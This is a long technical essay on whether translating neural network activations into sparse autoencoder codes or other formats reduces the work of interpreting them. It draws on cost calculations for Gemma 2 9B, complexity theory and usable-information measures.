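# Whether re-encoding neural network activations makes them cheaper to interpret

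## What re-encoding is and which costs it can change

Re-encoding means translating a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into another format and reading the translation instead. The new format may be a long list of features, nearly all of them at zero, or a paragraph of English. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, re-encode activations because the raw numbers are hard to read. Whether this reduces the total work of reading or only moves it into the translating depends a good deal on what the reader wants to know and how often.

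In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr pointed out that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. For example, Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and it is hardest to multiply in the Roman form. Marr also noted that switching between representations takes work. Electronic circuits suit binary, but people supply and want decimal, so an engineer must either convert at both ends or accept less efficient circuits that calculate in decimal. General-purpose computers convert to binary, while pocket calculators work in decimal, presumably because they do so little arithmetic between one conversion and the next.

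*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports the same effect in neural networks produced by a compiler, Tracr, so their computation was known in advance. Some of these networks detect the token pair AB. If the coordinate system includes an "AB detected" coordinate, a readout that only adds up separate contributions is enough. If it has only the labels of the current and previous tokens, adding no longer works and the readout has to combine the two labels, even though the underlying computation is the same.

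### Activations, dictionaries and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer, and *d* is the number of entries in that vector. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google DeepMind, has 42 layers and a *d* of 3,584 (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*).

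An activation is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a basis is a choice of axes for that space. Changing the basis changes the numbers without losing information, but it can greatly affect how easy they are to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares activations to the memory of a running program. Someone who reverse-engineers a program must first divide its memory into variables, because an instruction like y = x + 5 means nothing until they know what x and y are. In a network, the convenient variables would be the neurons, the individual units of a layer. Neurons sometimes work as variables, since many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes natural ones. But often they don't. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic,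 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works only when few features are active at once, as an example in two dimensions shows. Three arrows of length one, drawn from the centre of a plane 120 degrees apart, each stand for a feature. If only the first feature is active, the activation is the first arrow. Its scores against the three arrows, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative scores to zero gives the right answer, 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are active together, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule finds the right features but at half their strength. If all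 three are active, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Neurons that respond to unrelated things do not prove it, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

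If superposition does occur, the goal is to find a dictionary, which is a list of *m* directions, usually with *m* larger than *d*, whose weighted sums approximate the activations. The weights for one activation, nearly all of them zero, are its sparse code. A dictionary with *m* larger than *d* is not strictly a basis, because many different weighted sums give the same activation. Requiring most weights to be zero narrows the choice among them.

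A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that produces such codes in a single pass. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two equations:

```
f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)        (encoder)
x̂(f) = W_dec f + b_dec           (decoder)
```

Here x is the activation and f is its sparse code. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row of *d* weights for each feature. To score a feature, the encoder takes the dot product of its row with x and adds a constant from b_enc. The function σ then sets most scores to zero, and the results are the entries of f. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and the decoder sums them, weighted by the entries of f, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in f.

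SAEs differ mainly in σ. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps only the scores above it, unchanged. TopK, the main alternative, keeps the *k* highest scores in the whole list and drops the rest. This difference affects the costs, as explained below.

A linear probe is much simpler. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to collect labelled examples, such as passages with and without harassment, and train a logistic regression classifier on the activations of one layer. This produces *d* weights and a constant. To use the probe, one multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, then adds the products and the constant. A probe can also take the sparse code as its input, and then it needs weights only for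 the features it uses.

### What can count as a cost

Computing time is the easiest resource to measure, and memory is the next easiest. Re-encoding can reduce the disk space needed to store activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) estimates that the sparse codes of 24 million tokens take up about 12 GB per layer, or some 500 bytes a token. These codes come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of a network component from its input. A raw activation of the smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 numbers and takes up about 9,200 bytes at 32-bit precision. Sparse codes take up less space because their zeros are not stored. Written out in full, a code of 16,384 entries is more than four times as wide as the Gemma 2 9B activation it replaces. The SAE, with about 117 million weights, also has to be held in memory. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find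 Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same matrix for encoder and decoder, which halves the number of weights.

Interpreting activations can also require labelled data, though more computation can often replace some of it. Tillman and Mossing compare probes with prompting a language model to say whether a passage contains harassment. The prompt needs no labelled examples, but the model has to process extra tokens every time. The probe can add almost no computation, since it reads activations that the model has already computed, but it may need many labelled examples first.

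Reading the features also takes effort, whether a person or another model does it. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates that interpreting and evaluating one feature costs about $0.0235. At that price, a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $385. Re-encoding also loses accuracy, because x̂ only approximates x. Lieberum and colleagues measure this loss by replacing x with x̂ in the model and recording how much worse the model predicts the next token. A reader who sees only the code cannot see what the SAE failed to capture.

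How often each step has to be done matters just as much. A dictionary is trained once, encoding is repeated for each activation, and a readout is repeated for each question, where a question is something like "does this passage contain violence?" put to one activation. How often a step is repeated can also depend on how the work is arranged. In *Circuit Insights*, the caching step takes about 5 GPU-hours. In principle it has to be done for every activation, but for a fixed set of texts it only needs to be run once. Analysing 1,000 features then takes about 8 more GPU-hours.

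In Tillman and Mossing's prompting example, naming the category before the passage means the model must process the whole passage again for each category. Putting the category at the end lets the model process the passage once for all categories, with only a short suffix added for each. Most of the computation is then done once per activation instead of once per question. An SAE encoder is meant to make the same kind of shift.

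### When re-encoding pays for itself

Suppose a reader has *N* activations and puts *Q* questions to each. A direct readout costs *r* per question, so the direct route costs *NQr* in total. Re-encoding costs *T* once, *e* for each activation and *s* for each question afterwards, which comes to *T* + *N*(*e* + *Qs*). The second total is smaller when

```
N(Q(r − s) − e) > T
```

Re-encoding can produce a net saving only if the bracket is positive. If answering *Q* questions saves less than encoding one activation requires, a larger *N* increases the loss.

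Gemma 2 9B gives concrete numbers. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features for every layer of this model. For the readout, take the probe that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* when they wanted one that was easy to interpret: it uses 16 features. Counting multiplications only:

| Operation on one activation | Multiplications |
|---|---|
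| Linear probe on the raw activation | 3,584 |
| Full encoder, all 16,384 features | 58,720,256 |
| Probe on 16 features of a finished code | 16 |
| The 16 encoder rows alone, then the probe | 57,360 |

Each question takes 3,568 fewer multiplications after encoding. The encoding itself takes 58,720,256, so even if *T* is zero, a reader must ask about 16,500 questions about the same activation before encoding reduces the total number of multiplications.

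The break-even point is so close to the number of features because each row of the encoder does the same computation as one raw probe, 3,584 multiplications and a sum. Running the encoder therefore takes as much computation as running 16,384 probes, and it saves computation only if the reader would have run about that many anyway. The size of the activation barely affects the break-even point, but a dictionary of a million features raises it to about a million questions.

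Real uses are far from this. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, which is a large collection for the field. Running raw probes for all 113 tasks on one activation takes about 405,000 multiplications. Using the encoder takes 145 times as many.

A positive *T* reduces the saving from re-encoding. With 20,000 questions per activation, the encoder route saves about 12.6 million multiplications per activation. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their 16,384-feature SAEs on 4 billion activations. Even if training on an activation took no more multiplications than encoding it, and it takes more, the reader would need to analyze nearly 19 billion activations to save as many multiplications as training used. Google DeepMind published the weights, though, so for an outside user *T* includes only the labelling.

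A probe that uses only 16 of the 16,384 features does not require computing the rest if the SAE uses JumpReLU. Each feature has its own threshold, so the reader can compute the 16 relevant rows and ignore the others. This takes 57,360 multiplications, about a thousandth as many as computing every feature but still 16 times as many as the raw probe. TopK requires computing every feature's score, because whether one feature survives depends on all the other scores. Tillman and Mossing trained a TopK SAE, but before probing they replaced TopK with a JumpReLU that had one threshold for all features, which made the features independent of one another.

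In this example, the factor of 16 exists only because of the thresholds. A weighted sum of 16 linear scores is itself a linear score, so without the thresholds the 16 rows would combine into a single list of 3,584 weights, which would be an ordinary raw probe.

These amounts are all small compared with the computation needed to run the model. Gemma 2 9B has about 8.3 billion parameters outside its embedding table, and processing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. The full encoder at one layer adds 0.7 percent to that. Encoders of the same size on all 42 layers would add about 30 percent, and one encoder with a million features would add about 45 percent, which is enough to matter to someone who monitors every token. Barez and colleagues note that small dictionaries can be preferable for monitoring for this reason. The number of multiplications is also an imperfect measure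 of running time. When Lieberum and colleagues trained small SAEs, moving the data onto the chip took longer than the arithmetic.

The calculation's larger omission is the work of finding the readout. Fitting the raw probe's 3,584 weights takes labelled examples. So does finding the right 16 features, at least by the method of Kantamneni and colleagues, who encoded the training examples in full, compared each feature's average strength in the two classes, and kept the features with the largest difference. If a dictionary already has good labels for its features, a reader might instead look up the feature and need few or no examples, but how often that works is an empirical question.

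The sum also leaves out the value of understanding the readout. A list of 3,584 weights on unnamed axes gives a reader very little idea of what the probe responds to, but features can come with descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues examined candidate features for a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room". These included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. The descriptions make it easy to see that the second is probably an accident of the training data, though on average the researchers' SAE probes were no more accurate than probes on raw activations. The descriptions also took extra computation, because they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them.

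## What complexity theory says about a change of format

The multiplication counts above apply to one kind of encoder. Computational complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, sets a limit for every possible encoder.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most n^c steps on an input of length n, for some fixed c. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a Computational Complexity post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs.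 No known method finds such a group much faster than trying every set of 300.

Researchers have linked tens of thousands of problems to this one by reductions, so either all of them are tractable or none are. A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then no NP-hard problem is tractable.

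A reduction is itself a change of format, so the theory applies to re-encoding almost directly.

### The encoder pays for what the reader saves

Let f(a) be the answer to some question about an activation a. An encoder E turns a into a code E(a), and a readout g extracts the answer from the code, so g(E(a)) = f(a). Running E and then g is one way to compute f, and the cheapest way cannot cost more than that:

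```
cost(f) ≤ cost(E) + cost(g)
```

It follows that cost(f) − cost(g) ≤ cost(E). The left side is the computation the reader avoids by starting from the code, and the encoder has done at least as much. In the extreme case, the encoder computes f(a) itself and writes it in front of a, so the readout only copies the first entry, which takes almost no computation.

A polynomial-time encoder cannot make an intractable question tractable. Suppose the encoder E takes at most n² steps on an activation of length n. Its code then has at most n² symbols, so a readout that takes m³ steps on a code of length m takes at most n⁶. Encoding and readout together take at most n² + n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial, so a question that is tractable on the code is also tractable on the activation. If another polynomial-time procedure turns codes back into activations, the converse also holds, because a reader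 can decode first and then answer the question from the activation.

An SAE's encoder takes about *m* times *d* multiplications, which is polynomial, so it cannot turn an NP-hard question about activations into a tractable one about codes. But its decoder returns only an approximation x̂ of the activation x, so the code may not contain enough information to answer a question that is easy to answer from the activation.

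The argument describes how the amount of computation required changes as networks and inputs get larger. The word "polynomial" has no meaning for a single fixed size, such as Gemma 2 9B's *d* of 3,584.

### Rotations and parities

Rotating the activation space does not change what a linear readout can compute. If a rotation R is applied to both the readout's weights w and the activation x, their dot product stays the same, so (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for every activation x. For example, if x = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), the score is 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.41, 2.83) and (0.71, 0.71), and the score is still 3.

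Rotating the weights does change the amount of arithmetic, from one multiplication to two. But if a model stored 3,584 features in perpendicular directions, a well-chosen rotation could align each one with an axis, and the reader could then look up any feature without multiplying. Applying that rotation to one activation takes 3,584² multiplications, or about 12.8 million, as many as 3,584 raw probes take.

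Parity behaves differently. The parity of *n* bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A computer can calculate it with *n* − 1 operations, but no linear readout can compute it for two or more bits. Suppose weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b gave a positive score exactly when the parity of two bits is 1. The scores for 10 and 01, w₁ + b and w₂ + b, would both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would be positive. The scores for 00 and 11, b and w₁ + w₂ + b, would both be zero or less, but they have the same sum, which is a contradiction. With more bits, holding all but two of them at zero leads to the same contradiction.

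An encoder with two features lets a linear readout compute the parity of x₁ and x₂. Let the first feature be x₁ + x₂ and the second be x₁ + x₂ − 1, with negative values set to zero. The first minus twice the second is 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four possible inputs, which is the parity. A linear readout could not compute this from the original inputs, even though the total computation is small. The inequality still holds, provided that cost(f) accounts for every way of computing f. Someone who can apply only linear readouts needs much more work to compute f than a computer does, so a nonlinear encoder can save that person far more work than its own arithmetic requires. The next section discusses how much information a representation holds for a particular kind of reader.

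An encoder might instead compute in advance a code from which weighted sums recover the parity of every subset of the *n* bits. There are 2^n subsets, and the code needs 2^n coordinates, counting the readout's constant as one. This is because any two different parities agree on exactly half of the possible inputs. Their lists of values over all inputs, written as +1 and −1, are therefore perpendicular, and weighted sums of fewer than 2^n coordinates cannot produce 2^n perpendicular lists. A readout that only has to get the sign right can use fewer coordinates, but it still needs at least 2^(n/2). For 20 bits, the full code has about a million coordinates. For 300 bits, it would have about 2 × 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

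### Savings that the argument leaves open

Polynomial time is a coarse measure. Both 3,584 multiplications and 58,720,256 are polynomial, so the tractability result does not affect the comparison of probes and encoders in the previous section. Theorists have used finer conjectures to argue that particular polynomial running times cannot be reduced. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero, needs about n² steps. Another was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points needs about n³. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Bill Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Anthropic has reduced these to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. The gain is tiny (for a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent below n²), but both conjectures are false, so theorists can no longer use them to show that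 a polynomial saving is impossible.

Many questions can also share the work of one encoding. For *Q* questions, the inequality becomes

```
cost(f₁, …, f_Q) ≤ cost(E) + cost(g₁) + … + cost(g_Q)
```

The saving on each question is still at most cost(E), but the reader runs E only once and may get the saving on all *Q* questions. For example, finding a number in an unsorted list of a million can take a million comparisons. Sorting the list takes about 20 million, but each search then takes only about 20, so sorting reduces the total work after about twenty searches. The effect is smaller for parities. Computing all the parities of 20 bits separately takes about 9.4 million operations, while building each one from the parity of a smaller subset takes about a million in total. An SAE encoder has no such shortcut, because it computes each feature's score separately.

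Discarding information makes a code shorter and can reduce the computation needed to read it, but it limits the questions that can be answered from it. Simas (2026) states in *Less Is Harder Than More* that a readout can recover the answer if and only if no two inputs with the same code need different answers. One of Simas's examples is a controller with two hazard sensors and six diagnostic ones. It brakes when the hazard sensors read 00, steers when they read 01 and otherwise continues. The diagnostic sensors don't affect its action, so an engineer can remove all six. Removing the second hazard sensor would give 00 and 01 the same code, and no readout could then determine whether to brake or steer.

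Checking whether a code has discarded necessary information can take a lot of computation. If the system is given as a compact circuit, checking that one input is safe to drop is coNP-complete. A single counterexample proves that it is not, but finding one may take a very long search. Tests on a sample can also mislead. Simas studied a digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but fifteen were necessary over all 4^16 possible combinations, about 4.3 billion. Researchers also use samples of text to measure the accuracy that an SAE loses, so a small average loss does not guarantee that the code keeps the distinction a particular reader cares about.

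Padding the input can make a question look tractable without reducing the work. Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, so the same number of steps counts as faster on a longer input. A full table of a function of *n* bits has 2^n rows, and scanning every row takes polynomial time relative to the table but exponential time relative to a compact circuit for the same function. Writing numbers in unary, as rows of strokes, has the same effect. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 digits in binary and a million strokes in unary, so an algorithm that takes a million steps is slow relative to the binary input and fast relative to the unary one. Sparse codes do not benefit from this effect, because using 16,384 entries in place of 3,584 is only modest padding.

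### Compiling once and asking many times

Some of the work may depend only on things that stay fixed. Knowledge compilation, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies this case. Its practitioners translate a fixed body of knowledge, usually a Boolean formula, into a format that makes later queries easy. They accept a slow translation because they do it only once. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared formats by how compactly each can express a function and by which queries and transformations it supports in polynomial time. More compact formats tend to support fewer of these operations.

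Free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs) illustrate the conflict. An FBDD is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the input bits, in which no path tests the same bit twice and every path ends at "true" or "false". Unlike in a decision tree, two branches may lead to the same later test. To find out whether any input makes the function true, a reader only has to look for a path to "true". The same question is NP-complete for an ordinary Boolean formula.

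No polynomial-time procedure can translate every formula into an FBDD unless P = NP. The size of the diagram also varies greatly with the function. The parity of 20 bits needs a decision tree with 1,048,576 endings but an FBDD with only 39 tests, because the FBDD only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. But in 1991 Randal Bryant proved that for the middle digit of the product of two n-bit numbers, any decision diagram that tests the bits in one fixed order grows exponentially with *n*, while a circuit needs only about n² gates. For large *n*, such a diagram would be too large to store, even with unlimited time for the translation.

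Marco Cadoli and co-authors studied this limit in general in *Preprocessing of Intractable Problems* (2002). They split each problem into a fixed part and a varying part, and allowed unlimited computation on the fixed part provided the result was polynomial in size. Some problems become tractable this way, but others almost certainly do not, including deciding whether a fixed formula implies a given clause (a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold).

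One formula can contain all the hard cases of a given size. With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible clauses of three different variables, each plain or negated. A master formula can include all these clauses, each with its own switch. Turning on a set of switches selects a formula, which has no solution exactly when the master formula implies that at least one of those switches is off. The master formula depends only on the number of variables. If it had a short compiled form that gave fast answers, then one precomputed form for each size would make every such problem easy. Theorists consider this very unlikely, because several complexity classes above NP would then collapse into one.

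Training a dictionary is this kind of preprocessing, with the model fixed while the activation and the question vary. Even unlimited training would therefore probably not yield a dictionary of moderate size, with a fast encoder and a fast readout, that answers an NP-hard question correctly for every activation. Training can speed up computations that already took polynomial time, or produce a dictionary that works for the activations that actually occur but fails on others.

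### Explanation queries on three kinds of model

Most questions people ask about a single activation, such as those a linear probe answers, are tractable even without re-encoding. Hard questions arise when the answer depends on many other inputs the model could have received.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: FBDDs, perceptrons (a weighted sum with a threshold, like a linear probe) and multilayer perceptrons (ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero). Its example is an author whose paper an automatic system has rejected. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a small set of facts that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper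 contains, such as "more than 10 pages and a font below 11 point". The author might also ask how many of the possible papers sharing certain features the system would accept.

| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most *k* inputs that flips the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer inputs guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
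| Does this given set of inputs guarantee the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ, a class above NP, contains the problems that an NP procedure could solve if it could get the answer to any NP question in a single step. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting all the solutions of a formula instead of finding one.

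The first three rows are easy for a perceptron because each input contributes to the score separately. Take weights of 5, 3, −2 and 1, a constant of −2 and the input 1, 1, 0, 1. The score is 7, so the output is "yes". Flipping the four inputs would lower the score by 5, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Flipping the first leaves 2, and flipping the second as well leaves −1, so at least two inputs must be flipped to change the output. Ranking the inputs by their effect finds this answer without trying every subset. On an FBDD, an algorithm starts from the endings and works back to the first test, computing the answer at each test from the answers just below it.

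Multilayer networks have no such shortcut in general, because they can simulate any Boolean circuit. A ReLU unit with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 acts as a NOT gate. A unit that adds *n* inputs and subtracts *n* − 1 acts as an AND gate, since its output is above zero only if every input is 1. Any hard question about circuits is therefore at least as hard for networks. This also makes it hard to find circuits inside a network, a problem covered in a later section.

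Translating networks into decision diagrams would re-encode the model itself. The table implies that no polynomial-time translation works for all networks unless P = NP, because the first query is NP-complete on networks and tractable on FBDDs. As with Marr's numerals, the best format depends on the question. Finding a small sufficient set is easy on a perceptron but NP-complete on a decision tree, while counting is easy on a tree but #P-complete on a perceptron.

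The last row also shows that the difficulty of counting can depend on whether the count must be exact and on how the numbers are written. Barceló and colleagues proved that exact counting for perceptrons becomes tractable if the weights are integers written in unary. With 3,584 yes-or-no inputs and realistic 8-bit integer weights, the weighted sum has at most about 459,000 possible values, and an algorithm can count the ways of reaching each one with about 1.6 billion additions. Trying every input would take 2^3584 steps. A polynomial-time algorithm can also approximate the count for a perceptron to any chosen accuracy. Under the usual assumptions, neither unary weights nor approximation makes counting tractable for multilayer networks.

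These are worst-case results, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. The proofs use networks deliberately built to encode hard puzzles. Questions about a trained network might be far easier to answer, but the table does not measure how often this is so. Barceló and colleagues also do not claim that low complexity is the same as being understandable to a person.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

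The results above depend on unproved assumptions. Assumptions of this kind fared badly in 2026, but P ≠ NP was still open on 3 December, according to the blog *Computational Complexity*. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine. The theorist Scott Aaronson disagrees about the timing and writes that a proof "is not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). Both expect P and NP to differ.

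If P = NP, every entry in the first three rows of the table would become polynomial, though the counting row might not. If P ≠ NP, every multilayer entry is intractable. Showing that finding a small sufficient set is strictly harder on networks than on FBDDs requires the stronger assumption that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. The limit on compiled formulas also requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no short precomputed aid for each input size makes NP problems solvable in polynomial time.

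Gasarch gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the conjectures that were disproved. In a document from about two years earlier, published by Computational Complexity in November, he noted that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The 3SUM conjecture had no comparable support, since only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to it. This is an argument from plausibility, but he identified a real difference in advance.

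The most prominent assumption to be refuted was the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula made of three-variable clauses, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, and Anthropic followed with its own. This running time is still far above any polynomial, so the refutation does not affect results that assume only P ≠ NP. It also has no practical effect for now, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recovered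 slightly weaker forms of many lower bounds that depended on ETH, using a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute.

In November 2026 Anthropic proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. It says that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. Although computing the permanent is #P-complete, the proof doesn't settle the counting row, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. Whether they can solve #P problems in polynomial time is still unknown, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

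The hardness results in the table already hold for networks with only a few layers, so they don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which treats the number of changed inputs, *k*, as small and asks how the running time grows with everything else. They showed that the smallest-change question is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, if the weights have few digits and each level of the W(Maj) hierarchy of complexity classes is larger than the one below. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) still relies on the field's standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], even after the refutation of ETH. But that assumption concerns only the bottom of a related hierarchy and does not imply that every level of W(Maj) is distinct.

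## How the saving depends on what the reader can compute

The limits above concern the amount of computation. In information theory, the standard measure is mutual information, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about an answer. Re-encoding the activation never increases it.

That measure, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, starts from entropy, the average number of bits it takes to state an answer Y under the best possible code. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the drop in the entropy of Y when one learns X:

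```
I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)
```

The data processing inequality states that I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. This holds because anyone who has X can compute t(X), so t(X) cannot support a conclusion that X does not. A re-encoding that loses nothing leaves the mutual information unchanged, and one that discards part of the activation, as an SAE does, can lower it but not raise it.

This assumes a reader who can compute t, and everything else, for free.

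### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They give the reader a family V of permitted prediction rules, for example all logistic regressions. A rule f takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one, so a rule that gave 50 percent loses one bit and a rule that gave 25 percent loses two. The definitions are then:

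```
H_V(Y|X)  = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over rules f in V
H_V(Y)    = the same, for rules that receive no input
I_V(X→Y)  = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)
```

The last line is the V-information. ("Lowest" here means the greatest lower bound, since a family may approach its best loss without reaching it.) V must also let the reader ignore the input, so an input never makes predictions worse and V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with errors of a fixed size, V-information amounts to the variance that a linear regression explains.

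Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with messages encrypted by RSA, a widely used cipher. In a toy version, a commander chooses one of four numbers with equal probability, encrypts it by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, and sends the result.

| Message | Order | Encrypted message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Retreat | 8 |
| 3 | Retreat | 27 |
| 6 | Attack | 18 |
| 8 | Attack | 17 |

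The order has one bit of entropy. All four encrypted numbers differ, so each one determines the order, and the mutual information is one bit with or without encryption.

Suppose the reader can use only a logistic regression on a single number, so the predicted probability of "attack" must rise or fall steadily as the number grows. On the plain messages, a curve centred on 4.5 with a weight of 2 has an average loss of about 0.04 bits, and steeper curves bring the loss closer to zero, so the V-information is one bit. On the encrypted messages, the two "attack" numbers lie between the two "retreat" numbers and both pairs average 17.5, so the reader does best by answering 50 percent every time. That loses one bit, so the V-information is zero. Decrypting the number, by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, increases the V-information from zero to one bit.

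A reader who can compare a number with two cut-offs would not need the decryption, because the rule "attack if the number is between 12 and 22" works on the encrypted messages. But real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast rule for reading them on an ordinary computer without the private key.

Re-encoding activations with a map t can raise V-information only if V, the set of rules the reader can compute, lacks some rule of the form "apply t, then f", where f is in V. Rotations and other linear maps therefore can't raise it for a linear reader, so any gain from an SAE must come from its thresholds.

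Xu and colleagues describe decryption as creating usable information, while Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, prefer to say that a feature map only makes existing information more usable. The formulas are the same either way. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, tweets from a hate-speech dataset gave DistilGPT2, a small language model, 0.649 bits of usable information about the label. When the researchers kept only words from a list of offensive terms, 0.563 bits remained. This crude re-encoding preserved 87 percent of the information the model could use, although the researchers warn that real hate speech is subtler than profanity.

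V-information measures only the benefit of re-encoding. It ignores the computation needed to apply a rule in V and excludes every rule outside V, whereas a real reader can usually get a somewhat better readout with somewhat more computation. It also leaves out the encoder's computation, which is four multiplications for the toy cipher and 58.7 million for the Gemma SAE. Labelled data does matter when V-information is estimated. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V, so a simpler reader needs fewer labels for the same precision.

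The measure is also defined only for a particular question Y, but people train a dictionary before they know every question they will ask. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed task. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Computation on the data can increase this amount too.

### The dispute over probes

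Researchers who probed language models faced the same problem. When a probe predicts parts of speech from activations, the activations might encode grammar, or the probe might have learned the grammar from the labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested a control task that gives each word a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. Only the probe can learn such tags, so Hewitt and Liang favoured probes, usually small ones, that did well on real tags and badly on random ones.

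Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued instead for using the most accurate probe. If probing means estimating mutual information, then every probe's loss is an upper bound on the remaining entropy, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. But they also proved that if a language model gives different sentences different activations, as BERT almost certainly does, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This follows from the data processing inequality, because one can in principle recover the sentence from the activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about BERT.

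Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. The researchers compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A BERT activation determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the activation contains at least as much information as the vector. Yet for Turkish parts of speech, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while the fastText probe left only 0.23. The BERT probe, trained on about 38,000 words, had not learned to extract all the information available. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should turn to ease of extraction, which they did not try to define.

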